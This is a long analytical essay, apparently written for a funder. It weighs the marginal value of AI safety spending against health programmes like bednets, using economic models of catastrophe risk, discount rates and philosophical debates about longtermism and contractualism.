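A country that pays for AI safety gets only part of the benefit, because if alignment research prevents extinction, it protects everyone. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home protected themselves most, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first.

Small countries therefore have little reason to act alone. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $3.4 billion to the United States, but only $50 million to a country of five million people with the same VSL. If that reduction costs $400 million, the small country does better to let the United States pay for it. Chevalier finds this pattern in asteroid defence, where Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States and other countries spend almost nothing. She also warns that if the United States slowed its AI industry, other countries might take more risks to attract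 the business.

AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each company may decide to race because the others will race anyway. Jones suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Agreements between countries can also make expensive measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but a group of countries could share the cost and all gain.

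### Doubts about the risk and the meaning of safety spending

The economist Danial Lashkari, who also commented on Jones's paper, asks whether planners should rely on a single probability. People who are *ambiguity averse* dislike not knowing the odds. Lashkari describes a planner who judges each option by its worst plausible case and picks the one whose worst case is best.

Planning for the worst case could raise or lower spending. If the planner knows how well safety research works but thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, she plans for 5% and spends more. If she thinks the research might achieve nothing, the worst case is that the money is wasted, so she spends nothing. Such a planner would need convincing evidence that research is at least somewhat effective before paying for any.

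The evidence about the risk is also weak. Lashkari lists several biases that may affect the best-known survey, which covered 2,778 AI researchers, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. Jones's baseline of 1% therefore allows for the survey overstating the risk. But when the model includes all ten years of costs, it matters a great deal whether the true risk is 1% or 5%.

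Lashkari's most practical question is whether safety spending can be separated from slower AI development. Jones's model takes future income as given, so the only cost of safety is the money spent on it. Most of the proposals Lashkari considers would also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a new system until it passes certain tests may cost very little in salaries and computers, but it also makes people wait longer for any medicines the system would help discover. A grant for studying existing models may cause no delay. A funder should count the benefits lost to delay when assessing the first proposal, but not the second.

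For comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, a danger whose probabilities are easier to predict. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would therefore have a precedent, but spending 15.8% would be unheard of.

### Slowing AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. In its model, catastrophe means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, whether or not they survive. The regulator wants to keep the whole industry's monthly risk of catastrophe below about 5%, and to delay each advance in AI by no more than 12 months so that a rival country can't catch up.

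Gan assumes that, at full speed, the dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example suggests a research productivity at which a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later risk. All of these numbers are judgements, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk.

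To meet the ceiling, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times safer, which means halving its risk nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as in the example, no plan can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

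One plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the suggested value. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power grows quickly, the company needs only an eighth of it to keep to the delayed schedule and uses the rest for more safety research. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the suggested value, a different plan would reduce customers' loss to 4.1%.

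Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable, and a funder could pay for it. It would also help show when slowing AI development is a mistake. In the model, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits the computing power for AI development raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous systems that nobody has learned to control.

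### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more broadly, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, that stopping technological progress is safe only if existing technology is safe. If nuclear weapons or engineered diseases already threaten humanity every year, stopping would leave people exposed to those dangers indefinitely. Faster progress could bring protective technology sooner. It would also make people richer and so, as Aschenbrenner had argued before, more willing to pay for safety.

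New technology brings risks of its own. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk if each experiment carries a fixed risk, but faster progress adds risk if rushing makes each one more dangerous. In that case, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, the safest rate of growth may be finite, but it remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

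Suppose that at today's pace it would take 100 years to develop technology that ends a 0.1% annual background risk of catastrophe, which adds up to a risk of about 10%. Suppose also that the experiments needed along the way add 20 percentage points, and that this part rises in proportion to the pace. The total risk is roughly 30% at today's pace, 45% at double the pace and 28% at 70% of the pace. If progress stopped completely, catastrophe would become almost certain in the long run. In this example the safest choice is to slow down somewhat.

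2PM goes further than the paper and argues that caution should never take the form of "braking". That doesn't follow from a safest growth rate above zero, because that rate could still be lower than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest rate may easily be high, but whether AI is now developing faster than that depends on how dangerous rushing is. Their argument gives a funder some reason to prefer safety research that can keep up with AI development over projects that only delay it.

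### Whose consumption pays for safety

In Jones's model, the money for safety comes from the average American's consumption. Shulman and Thornley compare the benefit with what Americans would pay for their own safety. Neither calculation accounts for what the money could do for much poorer people.

At Jones's η of 2, diverting a dollar from a farmer who consumes $1,000 a year reduces wellbeing more than 3,000 times as much as diverting one from the average American.

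## Comparing the next dollar for AI safety with the next dollar for poverty relief

At $5,000 per life saved, the funder's $100 million would save 20,000 lives if spent on health programmes. If only people now alive are counted, AI safety work matches that by lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2.4 in a million. Counting later generations can make the required reduction more than ten times smaller, and giving priority to poor children can raise it most of the way back to 2.4 in a million.

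### The current cost of saving a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives average costs for the money GiveWell directed to four programmes between 2022 and 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Bednets | $5,500 |

A bed net costs about $6 to provide, but most people who sleep under one would have survived without it, so it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death.

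A broader estimate is close to these. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expects the money to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The true average cost is probably somewhat lower because, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the 86,000 covers only grants intended mainly to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also paid for research and for programmes that raise incomes.

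### Breaking even for people now alive

The world has about 8.2 billion people. A safety programme that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by p saves 8.2 billion × p lives in expectation, so it matches the health programmes when

p = 20,000/8.2 billion = 2.4 in a million

At that rate, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $410 billion. If safety work could do it for $100 billion, it would save 82 million lives in expectation at about $1,200 each, a quarter of what the health programmes cost per life. At $1 trillion, each life saved would cost about $12,000, and the health programmes would be the better choice.

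Counting years of life instead of lives favours the health programmes, because they mostly save small children. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40, the break-even risk reduction rises to 3.7 in a million. It rises further if the catastrophe comes later, because people now alive will have fewer years left to lose. If it came in ten years and they each lost about 30 years, the break-even would be 4.9 in a million.

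### Adding later generations

A funder who also counts people not yet born has to value all the years of life that survival makes possible. In the simplest case, the catastrophe would happen now, the population would otherwise stay constant, and every year of life is equally good. At a combined discount rate of δ + h, survival is then worth 1/(δ + h) years of life for each person now alive. Here h covers only the extinction risk that remains after the AI danger has passed.

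The saved child's 60 years need the same discounting, which makes them worth

[1 − exp(−60(δ + h))]/(δ + h)

To find the break-even, the funder divides the value of saving 20,000 children by the value of survival for 8.2 billion people. The δ + h in the denominators cancels, leaving

2.4 in a million × [1 − exp(−60(δ + h))]

The part in brackets is the share of the discounted future that falls within the next 60 years. This share is 83% at a combined rate of 3%, so later generations add little. At 0.1% it is only 6%.

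The table shows the break-even for $100 million, in millionths. In the right-hand column, the saved children have a priority weight of ten relative to the people a catastrophe would affect.

| Combined rate, δ + h | Value of survival, years per person | Break-even, no priority | Break-even, priority weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | – | 2.4 | 24 |
| 3% | 33 | 2.0 | 20 |
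| 1% | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.1% divides the break-even by 14, to 0.14. A priority weight of ten then raises it to 1.4, which reverses most of the drop. A funder who hardly discounts the future but cares strongly about the worst off can therefore reach nearly the same decision as one who discounts at 3% and gives no one priority.

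A weight of ten isn't extreme. In the earlier example of lifetime priority, saving a poor three-year-old counted 4.4 times as much as saving a 40-year-old American when γ was 1, and 152 times as much when γ was 2. But the weight would have to be about 140 to cancel a fall in the rate from 3% to 0.01%. A longer expected future increases the value of survival without changing the priority weight the funder chose.

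A funder who is unsure of the rate should average the value of survival across the possible rates. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, survival is worth 5,500 years per person and the break-even is about 0.026 in a million, much closer to the figure in the bottom row than to the one above it.

Some people think it is no loss if future people never come into existence. For them, only the top row applies to extinction. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill point out that other AI disasters could leave a large population living under the control of an AI system or a dictator. Those people would exist either way, so preventing such a disaster would make their lives better. Safety work may therefore have some long-term value even for a funder who sees none in ensuring that future people exist.

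### What the formula leaves out

A delay before the catastrophe makes little difference at low rates. A ten-year delay raises the break-even by 1% at a combined rate of 0.1%, and from 2.0 to 2.7 in a million at 3%. An AI catastrophe would also cut short the lives of children saved by nets. A 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years reduces their expected gain from 60 years of life to 55, which lowers the break-even by about 8%.

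Population change matters more. If the population shrank by 0.5% a year after the danger had passed, then at a combined rate of 0.1%, survival would be worth 167 years per person instead of 1,000. That would raise the break-even to 0.85 in a million, six times the figure in the table.

The effect of economic growth depends on when it comes. If AI soon doubled everyone's wellbeing, including that of the saved children, the value of saving them and the value of humanity's survival would both double, so the break-even point would stay the same. If the improvement came after those children had lived out their lives, it would raise only the value of humanity's survival.

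The formula also counts the descendants of everyone who survives a catastrophe but leaves out the descendants of children saved by bed nets. Whether those children's descendants should count depends on how a death affects later population size.

### When saved children change the future population

*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares three models of how many children people have. In the first, parents follow social norms about family size, so a gain or loss of people lasts indefinitely. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so it returns to its old level after any shock short of extinction. In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use for modern societies, parents weigh the cost of children against other things they want, and the effects of a shock can fade, last or grow.

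In the first model, saved children have as many descendants as everyone else, so each of the 20,000 adds the same share of the future population as any of the 8.2 billion people who would survive an averted catastrophe. The length of the future then cancels out, and the break-even is 2.4 in a million at every discount rate.

At a combined rate of 0.1%, the break-even changes by a factor of 17 depending on the answer to this question about birth rates. A funder who thinks the extra population is equally likely to last or to disappear soon should use about 1.3 in a million, the average of 2.4 and 0.14. The extra population could disappear in several ways. For example, parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Alexandrie and Eden consider the Malthusian model a poor description of modern economies but suggest that AI could make it relevant again if machine labour grew until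 energy or land ran short.

For the Barro–Becker model, they describe a programme that would keep capital per person unchanged. For each life saved, it would spend $5,000 on bednets and $40,000 on new capital, such as infrastructure, for the person saved. World income is $12,000 per person, and about a third of it, or $4,000, goes to the owners of capital. At an assumed yearly return of 10% before depreciation, that implies $40,000 of capital per person. At $45,000 a life, $100 saves 0.0022 lives. If the extra population lasted and humanity's future contained 10^24 lives, that would add about 275 billion lives.

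This is roughly 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $100 spent on preventing pandemics, but only about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety, which is a trillion. The 10^24 multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their own estimate literally, since it requires the model to hold forever. They offer it to illustrate that preventing extinction may not be the only way to affect the very long run.

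They also make a more general argument. If governments care only about people now alive and divide their money well, the last dollar spent against each danger does equal good for those people. A longtermist with a small budget can then rank disasters by dividing the share of all present and future lives that each would remove by the share of present people it would kill. For extinction, this ratio is 1. A war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its capital would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged. In the models that link birth rates to wages and wealth, the population would then stay half as large as it would otherwise have been, so the ratio would again be 1.

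The starting assumption is hard to accept because governments are nowhere near dividing their money that way. The United States will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death at home, while health programmes abroad can prevent one for $5,000. According to a forum post about the 2025 book chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, real spending also rarely targets disasters of only one size. Money for pandemic preparedness, for example, makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely. According to the post, this narrows the differences between options but does not show which is best.

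Anyone who counts descendants as a benefit of bednets has to apply the same reasoning to contraceptives. GiveWell recommended a $10 million grant for contraceptives this year and rates it at 19 times its benchmark, but a funder who simply added up future lives would have to count the births the grant prevents as a loss.

### Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI

The trillion lives come from three inputs. Greaves and MacAskill found "no hard quantitative evidence" about what AI safety work achieves, so they chose figures they considered very cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, and assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million for $1 billion, or one in a million for the funder's $100 million.

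The third input is the expected number of future lives, for which the paper uses three values. The table adds a row for people now alive. The benchmark is the paper's figure of 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bednets.

| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 of safety work | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, their main estimate | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10^18, their low estimate | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
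| 10^14, humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8.2 billion, people now alive | 0.008 | A third as many |

With these cautious inputs, the choice between safety and nets depends entirely on whether future people count. But Greaves and MacAskill also cite experts who put the risk at between 1% and 10%. If the risk were 1% and $1 billion still averted a hundredth of it, safety work would save about three times as many present lives as nets.

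They also calculate what a sceptic would have to believe for bed nets to save more lives per dollar than AI safety work, even when future people count. If there are 10^14 future lives, the AI risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion averts only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 of safety work saves 0.001 lives. They consider these assumptions together unreasonable, though they accept that others disagree.

A funder can also reject their conclusion by adopting pure time preference, and they describe a rate of zero as nearly essential to that conclusion. The break-even table supports them. At a combined rate of 1%, the funder needs a reduction of 1.1 in a million to break even, and they estimate one in a million, so nets and safety are almost tied.

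### Average and marginal returns

The average effect of past spending can be a very poor guide to what the next $100 million would do. By 2012, NASA's survey of near-Earth asteroids had cost $71 million and found more than 90% of those at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining asteroids of more than ten kilometres would cost up to $1.2 billion. By their figures, each of those dollars would reduce extinction risk about 1/1,700 as much as a dollar spent on the original survey.

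The gap between the average and the marginal dollar is much smaller in global health, but it still matters. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants only if it expected them to do at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, while its average grant did about 16 times as much. A marginal dollar therefore did roughly half as much good as an average one. If the same holds for saving lives, saving the next life costs about $10,000 instead of $5,000, and every break-even in the table falls by half. The break-even for people now alive falls to 1.2 in a million.

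New money may push the cost up further. In July, Coefficient Giving raised this year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 to 2028 total $4.5 billion. Reid accepts that more funding lowers the value of GiveWell's next grant, and gives this as a reason to spend sooner, while saving lives is still cheaper. But he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

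Safety funding has grown even faster. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill described Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as the only major foundation focused on AI risk. They put its spending at under $30 million a year, less than 3% of what it expects to commit in 2026. They say their argument depends on how neglected the work is at present, and they are not sure it would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best projects for the long term. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the limited claim supported by the standard arguments from the broader view that the far future should still dominate decisions even after large investments.

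Jones's assumption that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% shows how growth in the field changes the comparison. With a risk of 1%, the effect of another $100 million depends on how much the field already spends:

| Yearly safety spending | Risk reduction from the next $100 million |
|---|---|
| $0.57 billion, grants in 2025 | 16 in a million |
| $1.85 billion, grants expected in 2026 | 5.3 in a million |
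| $4 billion | 2.5 in a million |
| $10 billion | 1.0 in a million |

Counting only benefits to people alive today, the next dollar does more good in AI safety than in health programmes that save a life for $5,000, until yearly safety spending reaches about $4 billion. If health programmes need $10,000 to save the next life, the limit is about $8 billion. The grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on safety, so actual spending is closer to both limits than those totals are.

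Safety work could therefore be the better choice for people alive today but stop being so in a few years. After that, its priority would depend on counting future people. An advocate who supports it for the sake of future people shouldn't tell donors that the danger to themselves and their families is enough to put it ahead of bednets.

### What an extra dollar of safety work achieves

Jones's figure of 0.01 is an assumption, and other assumptions give very different answers. This table converts the published assumptions into reductions for $100 million, then shows the highest combined rate, δ + h, at which safety work does at least as much good as health programmes that save a life for $5,000.

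| Source of the estimate | Reduction, in millionths | Highest rate, no priority | Highest rate, priority weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, calibrated baseline | 0.011 | 0.008% | 0.0008% |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.25 | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1.0 | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Shulman and Thornley, more realistic | 1.25 | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| Jones, effectiveness of 0.01 | 5.3 | Any rate | 0.4% |

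Only the bottom estimate makes safety work the better choice for people now alive. The middle three favor safety work if the funder also counts later generations and discounts them very little. With a priority weight of ten, the discount rates needed for this fall below 0.1%, so Stern's estimate of extinction risk exceeds them even if δ is zero. The funder would have to expect a safer future than Stern did. At the top estimate, the funder would have to be nearly certain of lasting safety.

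None of these estimates rests on measured results, and Shulman and Thornley's estimates cover their whole package, not just its AI spending. A grant can also do harm, for instance if it funds a technique for controlling AI systems that mainly helps a company release more powerful ones sooner. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by five in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a reduction of only one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to treat success and backfiring as equally likely. That seems right, but the chance of backfiring still reduces a grant's expected value.

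Another common error is to treat what a donor would pay for a reduction in risk as evidence of what the reduction would cost. Some longtermist donors have suggested paying up to $100 million for each cut of 0.01 percentage points in extinction risk. With eight billion people alive, that is up to $125 per expected life saved, which makes bednets look like poor value. But the donors were stating what such a reduction would be worth to them, and nobody had shown that a grant of that size could achieve it.

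### Handling a guess of one in a million

Few people can tell by intuition whether a grant would lower the risk by one in a million or one in ten million, and that difference can reverse the decision. It helps to estimate separately the total risk and the share of it that the grant would remove. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, a reduction of 2.4 in a million means removing about one part in 20,000 of that risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the same reduction means removing one part in 410, which is a far stronger claim to make for a single $100 million grant.

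The funder can also check a guess by applying it to the whole field. If every $100 million lowered the risk by 2.4 in a million, this year's $1.85 billion of grants would lower it by 45 in a million, or 0.0045 percentage points. Many people who take the danger seriously would find that modest. At one in a thousand per $100 million, this year's grants alone would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, more than the whole risk on Jones's assumptions.

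A funder with several plausible guesses should average them and check which one most affects the result. Suppose reductions of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 in a million all seem equally likely. The average is 2.8, just enough to beat the health programmes for people now alive. If the highest guess were 5 instead of 10, the average would be 1.5, too low to beat them. Nearly all the useful discussion is therefore about the highest guess and how likely it is. The funder should be especially wary of the most impressive proposal in a large pile, because its author has probably overestimated its effect.

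The small probability is a separate problem. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the more plausible ways their argument could fail.

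They give two replies. One is that refusing all such gambles has strange consequences, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Their argument uses a series of options that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later option has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly larger prize, and the last has almost no chance of winning. Anyone who prefers the first option to the last must, if their preferences are consistent, refuse an enormous increase in the prize at some step because of a tiny fall in the odds.

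They also reply that the probabilities here are not so small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts. They estimate that $1 billion of safety spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A donor who gives $10,000 towards it has only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and they admit that there are few examples in ordinary life of sensible people acting on odds like that.

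The donor's odds seem a poor reason to refuse, though. If 100,000 people each gave $10,000, they would fund the whole billion, and the programme would achieve no less because the money came in small amounts. The comparison with seat belts has a different weakness, which is that the risk of driving is calculated from road deaths, while the effect of a safety grant is a guess. A funder can accept acting on small probabilities and still ask for better evidence about this one.

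Paying for that evidence may be worth more than either proposal. Suppose safety work is equally likely to lower the risk by five in a million per $100 million and to achieve nothing. Its expected effect is then 2.5 in a million, almost the same as the break-even of 2.4 in a million for people now alive. If a $10 million study could show whether safety work is effective, the funder could put the remaining $90 million into the better use. The expected benefit would rise by about a third, even after paying for the study. Real studies would show much less, but Greaves and MacAskill make the same general argument for research into what works, and for saving money until better opportunities appear.

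### Benefits that cross over

Safe AI could help the poor a great deal. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures that Reid cites. If AI helped researchers develop a vaccine that halved those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save about 305,000 lives, 15 times as many as the funder's $100 million would save through health programmes.

Safety work should get credit for the vaccine only if it changes when the vaccine arrives. If the vaccine would have arrived anyway, the grant has added nothing, and if the grant helped prevent extinction, the calculation has already counted the lives of everyone who survived. A safety project that brought the vaccine forward by 24 days, perhaps by helping regulators trust an AI system sooner, would save another 20,000 people. A project that delayed it by 24 days would cause as many deaths as the health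 programmes would have prevented.

Health programmes also do more than prevent deaths. In a recent campaign in Nigeria, 16 million nets were enough to protect 27 million people, so the roughly 900 nets that prevent one death protect around 1,500 people. Many of them avoid bouts of illness, and some children miss less school and earn more as adults, though the extra earnings would matter less if AI had made their country rich by then. If these gains were worth half as much as the lives saved, the break-even for people now alive would rise from 2.4 to 3.7 in a million.

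## Dividing a budget when the principles are disputed

The break-even of 2.4 in a million comes from multiplying a tiny cut in risk by 8.2 billion people. Some philosophers reject that multiplication, whatever the values of δ, η and γ. They think a funder should help the person with the strongest claim, even when many weaker claims would add up to more.

### The contractualist case for bednets

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects. Scanlon imagines Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would briefly interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

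In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this idea to extinction risk and to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bednets. They argue in three steps:

1. Preventing a few grave harms comes before preventing any number of very small ones, as in Jones's case.
2. The same is true of chances of harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either her risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but her claim is so much stronger than anyone else's that you should probably help her.
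3. Bednets lower some people's risk of death by far more than work against extinction lowers anybody's.

Future people hardly affect the result. Any particular one of them is extremely unlikely ever to be born, so each has a minuscule claim, and contractualists don't add the claims together. They can still consider how many people are affected when the claims are of similar strength. For example, Fischer and his co-author would accept removing a 49% risk from 1,000 people before a 50% risk from one person.

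The children who sleep under the nets also have a claim to safety work, but a much weaker one than their claim to a net. If nets prevent one death for every 1,500 people they protect, they lower the average person's risk of death by about 670 in a million, and a small child's by more. A $100 million safety grant at the break-even point lowers the average person's risk by 2.4 in a million, so a mother in a malarial district would be right to choose the net for her child.

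The comparison changes with the size of the programme. A larger bednet budget protects more people without protecting each of them better, while a larger safety budget lowers everyone's risk further. If safety work kept the same effect per dollar, $28 billion would lower the risk by 670 in a million, and everyone alive would have as strong a claim to that spending as the average person has to a net. The right choice would then depend on whether 280 funders decide separately or together, which is strange.

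Rethink Priorities concedes that even contractualists should prefer AI safety work if the risk to people now alive were high enough and the work reduced that risk enough. Fischer and his co-author doubt that most people should believe both conditions hold.

Their step from harms to chances of harm is also open to question. Suppose Amy and the 200 others had to agree on a rule before learning who would be in which position. A rule of helping the person in most danger would leave each of them with a risk of about 1%, compared with about 0.25% under a rule of helping the 200, so everyone would choose to help the 200. A contractualist can answer that Amy is already in danger and that we owe a justification to her as she is now.

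Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that longtermism still fails if we judge by outcomes instead of each person's prospects. Curran describes a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but each citizen's risk would fall by only one in two million. Since everyone would live or die together, the chance that the research saves anybody is also only one in two million. Bednets, by contrast, almost certainly save some children, even though nobody knows which ones.

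Curran's objection applies to duties to help others. It gives people no reason to stop paying for their own safety, so a government can still spend its citizens' taxes on protecting them.

### Whether repeated choices neglect the poor

Even if no single safety grant harms the poor, years of such grants may leave them neglected. Hupfer calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection and compares the grants to a law that never mentions a minority group but gradually moves resources to better-off people nearby. She thinks that after ten years the group could reasonably say the law had seriously harmed it.

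Longtermists often reply that their projects cause no serious harm in the near term. Hupfer thinks this reply fails whether or not they absolutely forbid serious harm. If they do, repeatedly prioritizing the future is wrong and longtermism fails. If they allow serious harm when enough is at stake, tens of trillions of future lives will always be enough to justify it. In her view, longtermists must either accept neglecting present people or find a principle that sometimes puts them first, and she rejects the principles she considers.

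Falling returns are unlikely to solve the problem for a longtermist by making bednets the better choice before safety work has taken much money. With the lowest population estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's main comparison, $100 spent on safety work saves 4,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on nets. If returns fell in proportion to spending, the field would have to grow 4,000-fold before the next dollar did more good in nets.

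Mogensen offers a better response in *Staking Our Future*. He rejects the principle that people should do whatever is best when enough value is at stake. He compares Jones's pain with slightly milder pain for many more people, then with still milder pain for even more, and so on down to the viewers' annoyance. Helping the larger group seems better at each step, so with enough viewers the better outcome is the one in which the match continues. Yet rescuing Jones still seems permissible, and probably required.

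A longtermist who accepts this can say that a safety grant would do the most good and still recognise a duty to the poor. The duty needn't be absolute to hold in some cases where the stakes are large. Hupfer could fairly reply that this longtermist has given up much of what longtermists say funders ought to do. Mogensen's argument also doesn't establish how much money the duty requires.

So far, safety grants are too small to have caused the neglect Hupfer describes. If all of this year's $1.85 billion had come out of health aid, the loss would have been about 5% of the 2025 total. Governments cut aid by far more that year.

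### The cost of dismissing the long term

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows that it is difficult to deny consistently that gains to future people could ever outweigh gains to people now. A funder therefore cannot easily use that denial to avoid these disputes.

Suppose Ann is alive today, and a society can use its resources either for her or for later generations. A choice that large also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. The bottom row of the table shows an imaginary outcome that helps to compare the other two.

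| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the present | great life | okay life | okay life | – | – |
| Help the future | okay life | – | – | great life | great life |
| Imaginary outcome | great life | great life | okay life | – | – |

Helping the present is better for Ann and seems worse for nobody, since Dee and Eli would never exist. But the imaginary outcome is better than helping the present, because the same people exist in both and Ben is better off. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the imaginary outcome is also exactly as good as helping the future, because both contain two great lives and one okay life. Helping the future is then better than helping the present.

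Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up one of three principles. They could say that people's identities matter, or that making Ben better off at nobody's expense is no improvement. Or they could deny that if A is better than B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A is better than C. In another proof, Wilkinson replaces the assumption that identities don't matter with the weaker claim that any two outcomes with equally many people can be compared.

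Wilkinson then adds risk. Suppose the future people could have either great lives for certain or a one-in-1,000 chance of fantastic lives and otherwise okay ones. If the gain in wellbeing from okay to fantastic is more than 1,000 times the gain from okay to great, the gamble gives each of them higher expected wellbeing. People now alive have okay lives either way. So if a great future is better than helping the present, a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic future can be better too. Wilkinson shows that some risk-averse views support the same conclusion, so refusing to judge prospects by expected wellbeing doesn't necessarily avoid it.

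Most of these proofs keep the number of people fixed. To cover extinction, Wilkinson also assumes that adding one person with an excellent life doesn't turn an improvement into a change for the worse.

Wilkinson's results are about which outcomes are better, so contractualists can accept them and still say that the child with malaria should be helped first. The results also don't show that any real grant has a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the far future. Wilkinson thinks critics would do better to dispute empirical claims like this one, as Thorstad does when he argues that extinction risk may stay high.

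### What a democratic government can ask of its citizens

Shulman and Thornley think longtermist arguments are the wrong basis for government policy even if they are sound. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in extinction risk. It might pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, parks and many kinds of medical care. Most voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing a policy that people would reject.

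One proposal is for governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. US agencies already use these tests, and policies that pass seldom cost citizens much more than the benefits are worth to them. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation.

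Shulman and Thornley also argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy, because the best projects would pass the test anyway and additional projects would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak became a catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

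The claim of "almost as much" depends on AI safety work being fairly cheap for what it achieves. If the work has Jones's baseline effectiveness and all ten years of costs are counted, it fails a national test. A government guided by that test would then spend nothing on it, while a longtermist government might spend heavily. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual case for longtermism may even be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

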